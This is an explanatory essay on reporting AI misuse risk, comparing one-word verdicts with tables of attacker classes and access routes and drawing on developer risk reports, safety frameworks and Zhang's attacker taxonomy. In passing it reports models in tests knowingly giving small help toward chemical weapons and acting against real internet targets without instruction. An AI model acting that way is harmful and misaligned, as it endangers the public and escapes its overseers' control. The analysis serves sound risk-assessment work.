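# Reporting AI misuse risk by attacker class and access route, or as a single verdict

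## What a statement about AI misuse risk contains

AI misuse risk is the risk that a person or group deliberately uses an AI model to cause serious harm. AI developers publish statements about this risk for their own models, and government institutes and independent evaluators also publish assessments. Most of these concern chemical, biological and cyber misuse. A typical statement is a single sentence, such as "This model poses low misuse risk", but a statement can also be a table with separate judgements for novices, experts and states and for each way they could reach the model.

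A reader cannot tell from a one-phrase verdict such as "low risk" who the attacker is, or whether the attacker types questions into a public chatbot, holds a special account with fewer restrictions, or runs a stolen copy of the model. Nor can the reader tell which protections the developer assumed were working. The verdict also lacks a baseline, since the risk might be low compared with what a search engine or rival models offer. The evidence could be anything from a controlled trial to one specialist's opinion.

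Longer documents can have the same gaps. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve AI developers. Three developers (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) did not specifically describe an attacker for either cyber misuse or weapons of mass destruction. Others wrote "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining the terms.

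### Misuse, uplift and marginal risk

Misuse is deliberate. According to WDBO, the AI developer Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. Misuse excludes accidents, as well as damage that a model does without anyone having asked for it, which Anthropic rates separately.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) splits the risk into four factors: how many attackers there are, how often they try, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. The paper gives tentative estimates for nine attack scenarios. In seven, the estimated total risk was higher when attackers used the AI systems available at the time than when they used little or no AI, and all four factors contributed to the increase.

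Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success from using the model rather than the tools already available. Evaluators usually estimate it by giving the model to one group of people but not another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) includes a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and the other group could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders gave the control group's plans an average score of 25% and the Claude group's plans 63%, and Anthropic reported the ratio, 2.53, as the uplift. Plan scores are only a proxy for success, though, and every participant's plan contained failures that the graders considered critical.

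Some writers use the word "uplift" more broadly. In its September 2026 threat intelligence report on past misuse, Anthropic (2026) described uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, and looked for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

Marginal risk is the amount by which a model raises the total risk above what attackers could already do with existing tools. Uplift concerns the attacker's chances in an attempt, while marginal risk also depends on how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Both quantities need a baseline, and the baselines in use differ widely:

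- *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI.
- Anthropic's trial started from people with internet access and no Claude.
- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk, offers as the baseline for novel weapons a world with only the best AI models of 2023.
- In the February risk report, Anthropic used "marginal" for the risk that its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems.

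The choice of baseline can produce a low figure for marginal risk for a reason that has little to do with safety. If a model helps a novice far more than a search engine would, but four rival models help just as much, its marginal risk is close to zero relative to the rivals and large relative to the search engine. Anthropic therefore also gives an "absolute" risk, the level that would hold across the industry if every developer had similar models and practices. For known chemical and biological weapons, it judged both risks to be "very low but not negligible". Few one-line statements include that distinction, and a reader who sees only the word "marginal" has to find out which baseline the writer used.

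### Capability, safeguards and residual risk

A model's capability is what it can do for a user when nothing restricts it. Participants in Anthropic's trial therefore worked with a version of Claude without safeguards. The trial measured what the model could contribute to an attack, but not how hard it would be for an attacker to get that help.

Safeguards are the measures that limit misuse. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some run filters, often called classifiers, that block dangerous questions and answers as they appear. They also vet users who need fewer restrictions, monitor use, and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. No single measure has proved sufficient, as Zhang notes, so developers combine several in the hope that one will stop misuse that another misses.

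Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards, and it can be low even when a model is highly capable. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's most capable model in February 2026, beat the human baseline on all four parts of a laboratory-biology test that Anthropic used, and Anthropic could not rule out that it would significantly help people with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company still rated the risk "very low but not negligible" because of the filters, the vetting and the protection of the weights. It thought its weaker models added little risk because they could not help an attacker much, even with full access. A filter failure would therefore greatly increase the risk from a strong model but hardly change the risk from a weak one.

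A somewhat weaker model can also leave more residual risk than a stronger one. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, remove the model's refusals and run it without filters or monitoring, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Such a model may be only slightly less capable than a closed one. Zhang cites OpenAI's own tests, in which gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on practical questions about hazardous biology.

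Residual risk depends on which safeguards are actually running, and a developer can be wrong about which ones are. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes such a case from Anthropic's second risk report, of August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological filters did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors rated and tested its models. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them had no screening that would have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic later searched the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse, and thought it very unlikely that the gap had raised real-world risk. It still changed its verdict for February from "very low" to "low", even though the model was the same, because the first report had not considered this access route at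 all.

### Where the statements appear

When a developer releases a model, it issues a system card, also called a model card, which describes the model's abilities, limits, safety tests and protections. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, of July 2025, contains a well-known single verdict, which treats the product as "High capability" in biology and chemistry. Under OpenAI's policy, "High" refers to a model that could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the product could do this, and applied the label and its associated safeguards as a precaution. The label was not a measured result, a judgement about every kind of attacker, or a statement of the risk that remains with safeguards in place, though someone who sees only the word "High" could easily take it for any of these.

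Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months. Each report assesses all its models together, including those that only its staff use, and considers safeguards as well as abilities. The February report rates four dangers separately. Two of them involve misuse: known chemical and biological weapons in the hands of individuals or small groups with limited resources ("very low but not negligible"), and novel ones in the hands of better-resourced teams ("low risk, but with substantial uncertainty"). Cyberattacks have no separate rating. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the August edition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), found it odd that they were not among the core dangers. An overall "low" in such a report therefore covers only the dangers that the developer chose to rate.

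Both documents are based on the developer's safety framework, a standing policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers known weapons and less skilled people, and CB-2 covers novel weapons and well-resourced teams. For each, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the developer's products or by stealing the model's weights. The policy therefore already distinguishes between kinds of attackers and between access routes, although the company's headline ratings do not show these distinctions in a table.

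Outsiders write the remaining documents. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on the automation of research, a risk separate from misuse. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low". METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion and criticised the rigour of the argument. An evaluator can raise such an objection without proposing a different rating. Governments tend to cover a wider scope. The UK's AI Security Institute published the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 30 nations support. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks* (2026) describes it as a review of research on general-purpose AI as a whole.

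### One verdict or nine

Suppose that a developer has built a model called Heron and wants to state the risk that someone will use it to make a biological weapon. It could publish a single verdict, one word or grade for all attackers and all access routes:

> Heron poses low misuse risk.

Or it could publish a matrix, a table in which each cell joins one class of attacker to one access route:

| | Public product, all filters on | Vetted account, fewer filters | Stolen weights, no filters |
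|---|---|---|---|
| **Novices** | Low: filters stop most sustained help | Very low: few would pass the vetting | Very low: theft is beyond them |
| **Expert teams** | Low: filters stop the most useful answers | Moderate: a member could hold a genuine account | Low: few teams could manage the theft |
| **State programmes** | Very low: their own scientists know more than the product will tell them | Low: they have little need of it | Moderate, very uncertain: they might manage the theft, and the gain is hard to estimate |

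Both versions describe the same invented model. The first is a fair summary of the second if "low" means the typical rating, since seven of the nine cells are low or very low. A developer that reported the worst cell would have to write "moderate", so the verdict also depends on the rule for combining cells.

Unlike the sentence, the table specifies the attacker and the route, which some readers need to know in order to act. The people who approve special accounts at the company would look at the expert teams in the middle column, and the people who guard the weights would look at the bottom right. They could not work out those cells from the others, because skill does not predict uplift in any simple way. Across the scenarios in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI did not consistently help either low-level or high-level attackers more. But the table,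 like the sentence, omits the baseline and the evidence, so readers cannot tell a guess about a state programme from a judgement that may rest on a controlled trial.

A developer often has part of such a table already. In February, Anthropic assessed eight ways an attacker might get lasting help from its better-protected models, redacting one for public safety. It considered widely known methods of defeating its filters to be rare and abuse of a vetted account to be unlikely "though not implausible". It judged that stealing the weights would be very hard for most attackers, but did not extend that judgement to sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. The company summarized all of this as "very low but not negligible", and the summary of the whole report shortens that further, to low risk for each of the priority dangers. When the August edition appeared, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI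 risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the risks of the most serious harms were still low, though not as low as before.

Shortening the findings to a single verdict is reasonable because the decision to release, buy or regulate a model is often a yes or a no. A short verdict is also easy to remember, compare with last year's and quote in full. A nine-cell table of attackers and access routes gives readers more information but also more to misread, and they may remember only the most alarming cell. It is therefore unclear whether such a table informs its readers or confuses them.

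## Single verdicts and why decision-makers ask for them

Three kinds of single verdict are in common use. OpenAI gives a model a capability level, such as "High", based on what the model could do without safeguards. Anthropic uses an adjective, such as "low", to describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, grades each AI company on how it behaves. Readers can easily mistake any of these verdicts for a measure of how dangerous a model is.

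### Capability levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's safety policy, has two levels. A model is High if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". It is Critical if they could open up a new kind of route to severe harm, one with "no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI then defines both levels separately for each field that it tracks. For the two fields that involve misuse, the definitions are:

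| Field and level | What the model can do | Attacker in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| **Biological and chemical, High** | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | "Novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background |
| **Biological and chemical, Critical** | Enable the development of "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second |
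| **Cyber, High** | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | None |
| **Cyber, Critical** | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | None |

"High" in biology therefore refers to help for novices. It doesn't indicate whether the model would also help a trained virologist, because help for experts comes under "Critical". In cyber, neither level specifies whether the attacker is a lone criminal or an intelligence service. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and European rules, is a little more specific. Its "Tier 2" for cyber has almost the same definition as High, but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations".

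To test for these levels, OpenAI's evaluators use a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its strongest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a finished model. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs the scores alongside other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, and decides whether the model has reached a level.

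A separate Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could occur and matches each to the measures against it. The committee uses this report to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It also considers whether other developers have already released equally capable models. OpenAI's policy has no named ratings for the outcome of this second judgement, so outsiders are most likely to quote the level, which describes the model before safeguards.

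Levels in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* were harder to interpret in the first version, from December 2023, which had levels both before and after mitigation. A reader who saw "Medium" needed to know which of the two it was.

### Risk adjectives

Anthropic's "very low" and "low" describe residual risk, so they take account of the company's safeguards as well as what its models can do.

A developer can therefore assign a model an alarming capability level and still describe its risk in reassuring terms. *CB Threat Models*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic thought the model had probably crossed CB-1, its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, yet considered the catastrophic risk from the same threat "very low but not negligible". The statements are compatible because only the second takes safeguards into account.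 OpenAI's policy almost requires this combination. The company may release a Critical model only if it judges that safeguards have sufficiently minimized the risk, so it should find the residual risk acceptable for every Critical model it releases under its own rules. This would apply first to Astra, which OpenAI designated Critical in *Path to Astra*.

An adjective has no fixed probability, so two people can agree on "low" with very different numbers in mind. Neighbouring ratings can also differ by a single word, so leaving it out changes the rating. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would itself undermine the people using it, and called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered this risk low, but not negligible.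 Six months later, Anthropic raised a rating for misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low", and that one-word change made the news. The Axios headline came from a finding that the model had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests, whereas the rating mostly concerned what models might do without a malicious user.

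A change of adjective can also reflect either a higher estimate of risk or uncertainty about the estimate. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments in August "likely still support" a rating of "very low" for misalignment, but it chose "low" to reflect its uncertainty. A reader comparing the February and August ratings would naturally conclude that Anthropic had calculated a higher risk. OpenAI's levels have the same ambiguity, since it rated ChatGPT agent "High" as a precaution.

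### Company grades

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives each company a letter grade for its safety practices, such as how it assesses risks, what policies it has and how much it discloses. The grade can help a buyer or an investor decide which company to trust, but it is a poor guide to misuse risk. A company with no safety policy could get a bad grade even if its model is too weak to help any attacker. Careful procedures could earn a company a good grade even if an expert could use its model to design a weapon. A single company grade also gives no information about particular attackers or access routes, which may differ between two products of the same company.

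The grader's interests matter here, as they do when a developer rates its own models. The institute campaigns for regulation, and Axios reported that it was spending up to $8 million on pro-regulation advertisements.

### The argument from decisions

The case for giving decision-makers one verdict has four premises:

- A release decision is a yes or a no, so someone has to reduce everything known about a model to one answer.
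- A rule needs a trigger that its authors fix in advance. Otherwise, the people whom the rule binds can argue about its meaning once they have seen the results.
- Busy readers remember one item. If the author does not choose it, they will choose it themselves.
- Critics can hold a single rating against its author later, which is harder to do with a table full of qualifications.

A release decision can have more than two outcomes. OpenAI's committee can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or propose different deployment conditions. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, describes how Anthropic released the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general release with broader filters, while Mythos 5, with narrower filters, remained available by invitation only. A single rating for the model could not have justified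 both choices, because only the access differed.

Each of those choices was still a yes or a no, including Anthropic's decision about whether to sell Fable 5. But a person can make a yes-or-no decision using several ratings, just as a building inspector can refuse a permit because one item on a long list has failed. A developer could decide to release a product only if the risks from novices, expert teams and states each stayed below a set limit. The need for one answer therefore does not show that the people who decide, or those who read about the decision, should see only one rating.

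### Triggers fixed in advance

A developer that has spent heavily on a model has an incentive to interpret its test results leniently. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI companies lack incentives to be honest about the risks, given the money and power at stake. Publishing a threshold before testing limits how much a company can argue afterward that the results are acceptable.

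Capability levels serve this purpose better than adjectives do. OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in 2025, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, conceded that one could call the lower levels non-functional, but argued that they had helped people think about different models' capabilities by placing them on a common scale. A scale for comparing models is reasonable to want, but it has a different function from a trigger and could have more steps.

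A trigger also needs a response. When OpenAI rewrote the policy, it had not yet specified what it would do about Critical capabilities, as ailabwatch pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The policy required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and the company expected to update the policy before any of its models reached that level.

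On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra where that work did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in part of its training, which the company attributed to both this finding and a separate security incident. OpenAI also said that its framework would have to change, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. The Critical level led OpenAI to act within a day, but the company worked out much of its response only afterwards, which a trigger fixed in advance should prevent.

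Developers can also change the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers, according to The Next Web, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but says they do not meet the new definition. Someone who knows only that the models were below the threshold before and after the change would not notice that the threshold had changed.

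These cases show how a trigger can fail, but they do not justify abandoning triggers or preferring a single verdict to a more detailed statement. OpenAI's High level for biology is already a trigger for one class of attacker. A developer could define others, each with a fixed threshold and response, for experts using vetted accounts or for states using stolen weights. The developer would then have more thresholds to define and test, and might have no test that could show whether a model had crossed some of them, particularly those concerning states.

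### What the press made of the August report

Controlled experiments are a better test than examples of the claim that busy readers retain one item, but the coverage of Anthropic's second risk report is a useful illustration. The report, published on 14 August 2026, was 186 pages long and rated several threats separately, so journalists had to decide what to put first.

The Next Web wrote that Axios had led with the misalignment rating, "as did most of the coverage". That is one reporter's impression, and other outlets led with different subjects. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) opened with signs that the models were speeding up AI research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) opened with a model that Anthropic had built but not released. The Next Web itself led with the months when Anthropic's biological filters did not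 run on contractors' platforms, and argued that this was the most serious issue in the document.

These stories fit the premise to the extent that a news story usually has one lead. But the outlets chose different leads, and several led with an event or a new product rather than the ratings. An author who supplies a single verdict cannot count on readers to remember it, because they may remember the most surprising fact instead.

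The change in the misalignment rating also has little to do with misuse. A reader who saw only that Anthropic had raised a risk from "very low" to "low" could easily assume the change concerned terrorists or criminals, especially since such reports often use biological weapons as an example.

Some accounts garbled the structure of the ratings. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), a brief for security professionals, divided the risks into catastrophic harm, such as help with biological weapons, and "smaller hazards", such as a model tampering with an organisation's systems. It gave a rating only for the smaller hazards. SC Media took this description from SiliconANGLE, so the two articles count as one reading of the report.

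Closer readers counted misalignment among the catastrophic risks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a post on LessWrong, lists three threat models of catastrophic risk: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The commentary for security specialists lists four, because it separates known weapons from novel ones, as Anthropic's February report did. The Next Web likewise described the rating that rose as an estimate of catastrophic harm. SC Media's readers would have thought that the risk Anthropic had just rated higher was minor, and they would not have learned that automated research had a rating.

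A summary on the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), contains a different error. The headline implies that Anthropic raised a rating for cybersecurity risk, but Anthropic has no such rating. It raised its misalignment rating because of cyber incidents. The summary's text is labelled "AI generated" and does not represent the OECD's official views.

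The specialist commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, gives a much fuller account. It notes that two of the four ratings had worsened, one retroactively, and that neither had gone above "low". It also explains why cyber mattered so much in a report with no chapter on it. The UK's AI Security Institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet without anyone telling it to. The commentary calls the risk labels the "least interesting content in the document" and deals mostly with incidents, monitoring and the security of the weights.

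Even this careful reader may have confused two labels. According to the commentary, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but METR's review of the February report gives the rating at that time as "very low". One of them may be wrong, or they may refer to different statements by Anthropic. Ratings that differ by a single word are easy to confuse, and the short format gives the reader nothing else to check the label against.

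These are a handful of articles about one document, and nobody chose them as a sample. The journalists had read, or at least consulted, a long report with several ratings, so the articles are not evidence of what they would have written if Anthropic had published one overall verdict, or a table of attackers and access routes on the first page.

### Holding an author to a rating

A single rating gives critics a definite claim to dispute. METR objected to one "very low" rating, and Anthropic later corrected another, its February rating for known weapons. A vaguer statement, such as that the risk "requires continued attention", would have needed no correction.

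People inside the company also seem to have taken the word seriously. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review the August report with access to internal discussions. According to The Next Web, the review called the decision to raise the misalignment rating "genuinely contested", with senior people arguing on both sides. Staff have little reason to argue over a word that nobody will hold them to. They might argue less over one cell in a table of nine, and the table would then weaken the discipline that a single rating provides.

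But both corrections depended on more than the rating. METR could examine the argument because Anthropic had published its reasoning and shared further material privately. The change to the weapons rating came from the discovery that the company had overlooked a particular access route. Events rarely show whether a rating is right, since a year without a catastrophe is likely whether the risk is "very low" or "moderate". So critics have to test the claims behind the rating, for example that filters cover all traffic or that no novice could get through the vetting.

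The security commentary similarly praises the report's accounts of incidents as "specific, falsifiable claims". A detailed statement contains more such claims than a single rating, and a critic who finds an error can also see which part of the assessment it affects. Accountability is therefore as good a reason to publish the details with a definite rating as it is to publish the rating itself.

### Who asks for a single verdict

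The belief that decision-makers want single verdicts is mostly inferred from the decisions they face. A minister has to either sign a regulation or not, and an editor needs a headline. But neither fact shows whether they would choose a one-word rating or a table if an evaluator offered both.

Government rules are indirect evidence of what decision-makers want. OpenAI designed its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets numbered capability tiers for most of the risks it covers, though not yet for harmful manipulation. It also requires a yes-or-no decision on whether the residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI commits to documenting why it finds the risk acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions that justification might no longer hold. But the framework reflects one company's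 understanding of its obligations, and the officials who enforce the rules may want more or less detail.

The two OpenAI documents also define serious harm differently, with a much higher threshold in the company's own policy. The framework for regulators covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths, or a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The company's policy starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model could pose an acceptable risk of the larger disaster but an unacceptable risk of the smaller one, so an official who asks whether the risk is "acceptable" would also need to know which harm the developer means.

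Legislators sometimes ask for details. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about tests in which its models had attacked real systems, the office of US Representative Casar noted that the earliest incident had gone undetected for roughly three months. The office also returned to an earlier question about evidence other than the test transcripts, which an overall rating would not have answered. But the letter was part of an inquiry into past events, and inquiries depend on details, so it is weak evidence of what the office would want when deciding how to vote on a bill.

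## Dividing attackers into classes

Anyone who reports risk by attacker class has to decide what separates the classes. Attackers differ most obviously in skill, but also in money, colleagues, equipment and time, and an attacker can have plenty of one and little of another. Some researchers rank attackers on a single scale from weak to strong. Others score each resource separately and describe an attacker by the full set of scores.

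### RAND's ladder for the theft of weights

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, built a ladder for a 2024 report on protecting model weights. As Zhang summarises it, RAND sorts attempts to steal the weights into five levels of "operational capacity":

| Level | Who is behind the attempt |
|---|---|
| **1** | Amateurs |
| **2** | Professionals who take an opportunity |
| **3** | Cybercrime syndicates, or insiders |
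| **4** | Leading cyber-capable institutions, in a standard operation |
| **5** | The top cyber-capable institutions, in an operation to which they give top priority |

RAND describes the levels by headcount, knowledge, infrastructure, money and time. At level 2, for example, one person proficient in information security works for a few weeks with up to $10,000 and personal equipment. These details help a security team plan a defence, which would be hard if the attacker were described only as "a skilled hacker", who might have a weekend or a year.

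The same intelligence service could appear at level 4 or level 5, depending on how badly it wants the weights, so RAND in effect ranks operations rather than organisations. Level 3 combines syndicates, which have people and tools, with insiders, who may have neither but already have access to the building.

RAND's ladder works reasonably well because it covers one task, stealing model weights. It doesn't rank attackers by their ability to make a weapon or by how much a model would help them, and those rankings can differ. In the safety policy that Zhang quotes, Google DeepMind expects attackers with low to medium resources to gain the most help with weapons, but considers them unlikely to steal weights protected at RAND's level 3.

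### Zhang's six attributes

Zhang replaces the ladder with six attributes and scores an attacker on each. The last column of this table gives one of his two worked examples, a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical sophistication** (skill with AI models) | Types prompts into existing products | Expands what the field thinks possible | 2 of 5: runs and controls a model independently |
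| **Prior domain knowledge** | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5: some specific expertise, can plan an approach |
| **Organisational capacity** | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more | 1 of 5: works alone |
| **Operational infrastructure** | Publicly available resources | Large, sustained facilities | 2 of 4: shares a university laboratory |
| **Financial capacity** | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
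| **Time horizon** | Under 24 hours | Over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months |

Zhang concludes that a model would add little to this researcher's knowledge, because the researcher already has the relevant training. It might help more with planning the work. An evaluator worried about such an attacker should therefore test the model's help with planning more than its recall, and recruit experts instead of second-year undergraduates as participants.

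The example also shows that two people could easily score the same attacker differently. Zhang gives the researcher a 2 for skill with AI, the tier for people who run their own copy of a model, but describes someone with minimal experience beyond consumer products, which fits tier 1. The difference matters because a person who can run an open-weight model at home doesn't need to get past any company's filters.

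The evidence for the tiers varies in quality. For money, Zhang relies mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. He has much less data on expensive operations and calls the top tier a preliminary attempt. For time, he combines data on how long terrorists spent preparing with data on how long hackers stayed in a network before someone noticed them. Zhang acknowledges that these measures cover different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies.

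Five of the attributes have five tiers and one has four, which gives 12,500 possible profiles. No developer could rate a model against all of them, so each row of a matrix has to stand for a range of profiles. Zhang's system allows this, since an author can write "one month or less" instead of choosing a single tier. The rows can still have short names such as "novices" if the author also publishes the ranges.

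### What developers mean by "novice" and "well-resourced"

Few developers publish anything so specific. Zhang's survey of twelve safety policies, which covers the versions in force on 21 April 2026, includes these descriptions:

| Developer and field | Attacker | Explanation in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, biological and chemical | "Novice" | "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" |
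| **Anthropic**, chemical and biological | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | "undergraduate STEM degrees", as an example |
| **Microsoft**, weapons of mass destruction | "Medium-skilled" | "STEM education", as an example |
| **Amazon**, cyber | "Moderately skilled" | "undergraduate level understanding of offensive cyber activities or operations", as an example |

Anthropic classes someone with a science degree as having a basic background, while Microsoft classes the same person as having medium skill. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, sets a lower bar and refers to a person with only introductory experience of biology. If two of these companies each reported a low risk from "novices", the people they mean could differ by several years of training.

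"Well-resourced" is even less clear. Google applies it to states, Microsoft to an expert attacker, and Meta to a group of highly skilled people. None of the passages that Zhang collected attaches a budget to the term. In one of its descriptions of a cyber attacker, the small developer Magic avoids such labels and specifies a talented person at the level of a computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing power. That attacker would be hard to place on a scale of skill alone, because the description combines undergraduate-level skill with a large budget.

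Three companies (Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia) describe no attacker at all in their policies, and Anthropic and xAI describe none for cyber misuse. Zhang adds that major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have mostly published nothing on the subject.

Zhang uses ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct to show what can happen when assessors choose their own categories. A study of six rating agencies found that correlations between their scores ranged from only 0.38 to 0.71. Differences in what the agencies chose to assess accounted for 38% of the divergence. Nobody has made a similar calculation for AI misuse ratings, which are too few and too different in form to compare this way.

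### How Anthropic defines CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Each threshold specifies a kind of attacker and a kind of weapon. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use a known type of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

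A model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. Anthropic describes a hypothetical team that has plenty of resources but lacks a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. One example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top universities. The model has crossed the threshold if it would let the team do everything from design to deployment without recruiting such a specialist.

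This definition of CB-2 dates from May 2026. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, all three of its main elements were different:

| | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | For example, "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | A "well-resourced team" without a world-leading specialist |
| **Help from the model** | "Significantly help" | "Functionally substitute" for scarce expertise |
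| **Potential harm** | "Far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |

The required level of help went up, because a model can help a team a great deal without replacing the specialist the team lacks. The required level of harm went down, so Anthropic did not simply relax the threshold. However, the change in the level of help probably matters more for current models, because Anthropic concedes that they may provide significant uplift.

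Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public change log that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' documents, Anthropic presents the change as a clarification rather than a substantive revision. That is hard to accept when the attacker, the help and the harm all changed. But the new wording has some merit, because it at least lets evaluators ask specialists whether a model could do their job. Almost any good reference tool would meet the old test of helping an expert team "significantly".

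Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called the replacement of scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worried that Anthropic now considers only that one. A model could also make a catastrophe more likely by speeding up a competent team, without replacing anybody. More broadly, he expects Anthropic and its rivals to alter a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He wants them to honour thresholds even then, since the point of a commitment is to bind in advance. He accepts that rules can sometimes be loosened, because companies would otherwise avoid strict rules from the start, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them, especially when a decision is pending.

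Outsiders who apply the new definition can agree with Anthropic's result without settling this dispute. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a LessWrong post about the later model Claude Mythos 5.1, found it unlikely on the public evidence that the model had crossed CB-2. The reviewers judged whether the model could replace extremely specialised expertise, not whether it would have crossed the threshold as Anthropic defined it in April.

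The type of attacker had also changed before. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop weapons. By April 2026, its example was an expert-backed team, with no mention of a state. An unchanged matrix entry of "below threshold" for "sophisticated attackers" could therefore have referred to different attackers at different times.

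The developer can make such changes visible by dating each row's definition. In the first edition after a change, it can also rate the model under both the old and new definitions, so that readers can see how much of any difference in the rating comes from the wording. This takes extra work, and the developer may now consider the old definition misguided. But without both ratings, nobody can tell from the two editions whether the risk has risen.

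### Attackers who don't fit the three classes

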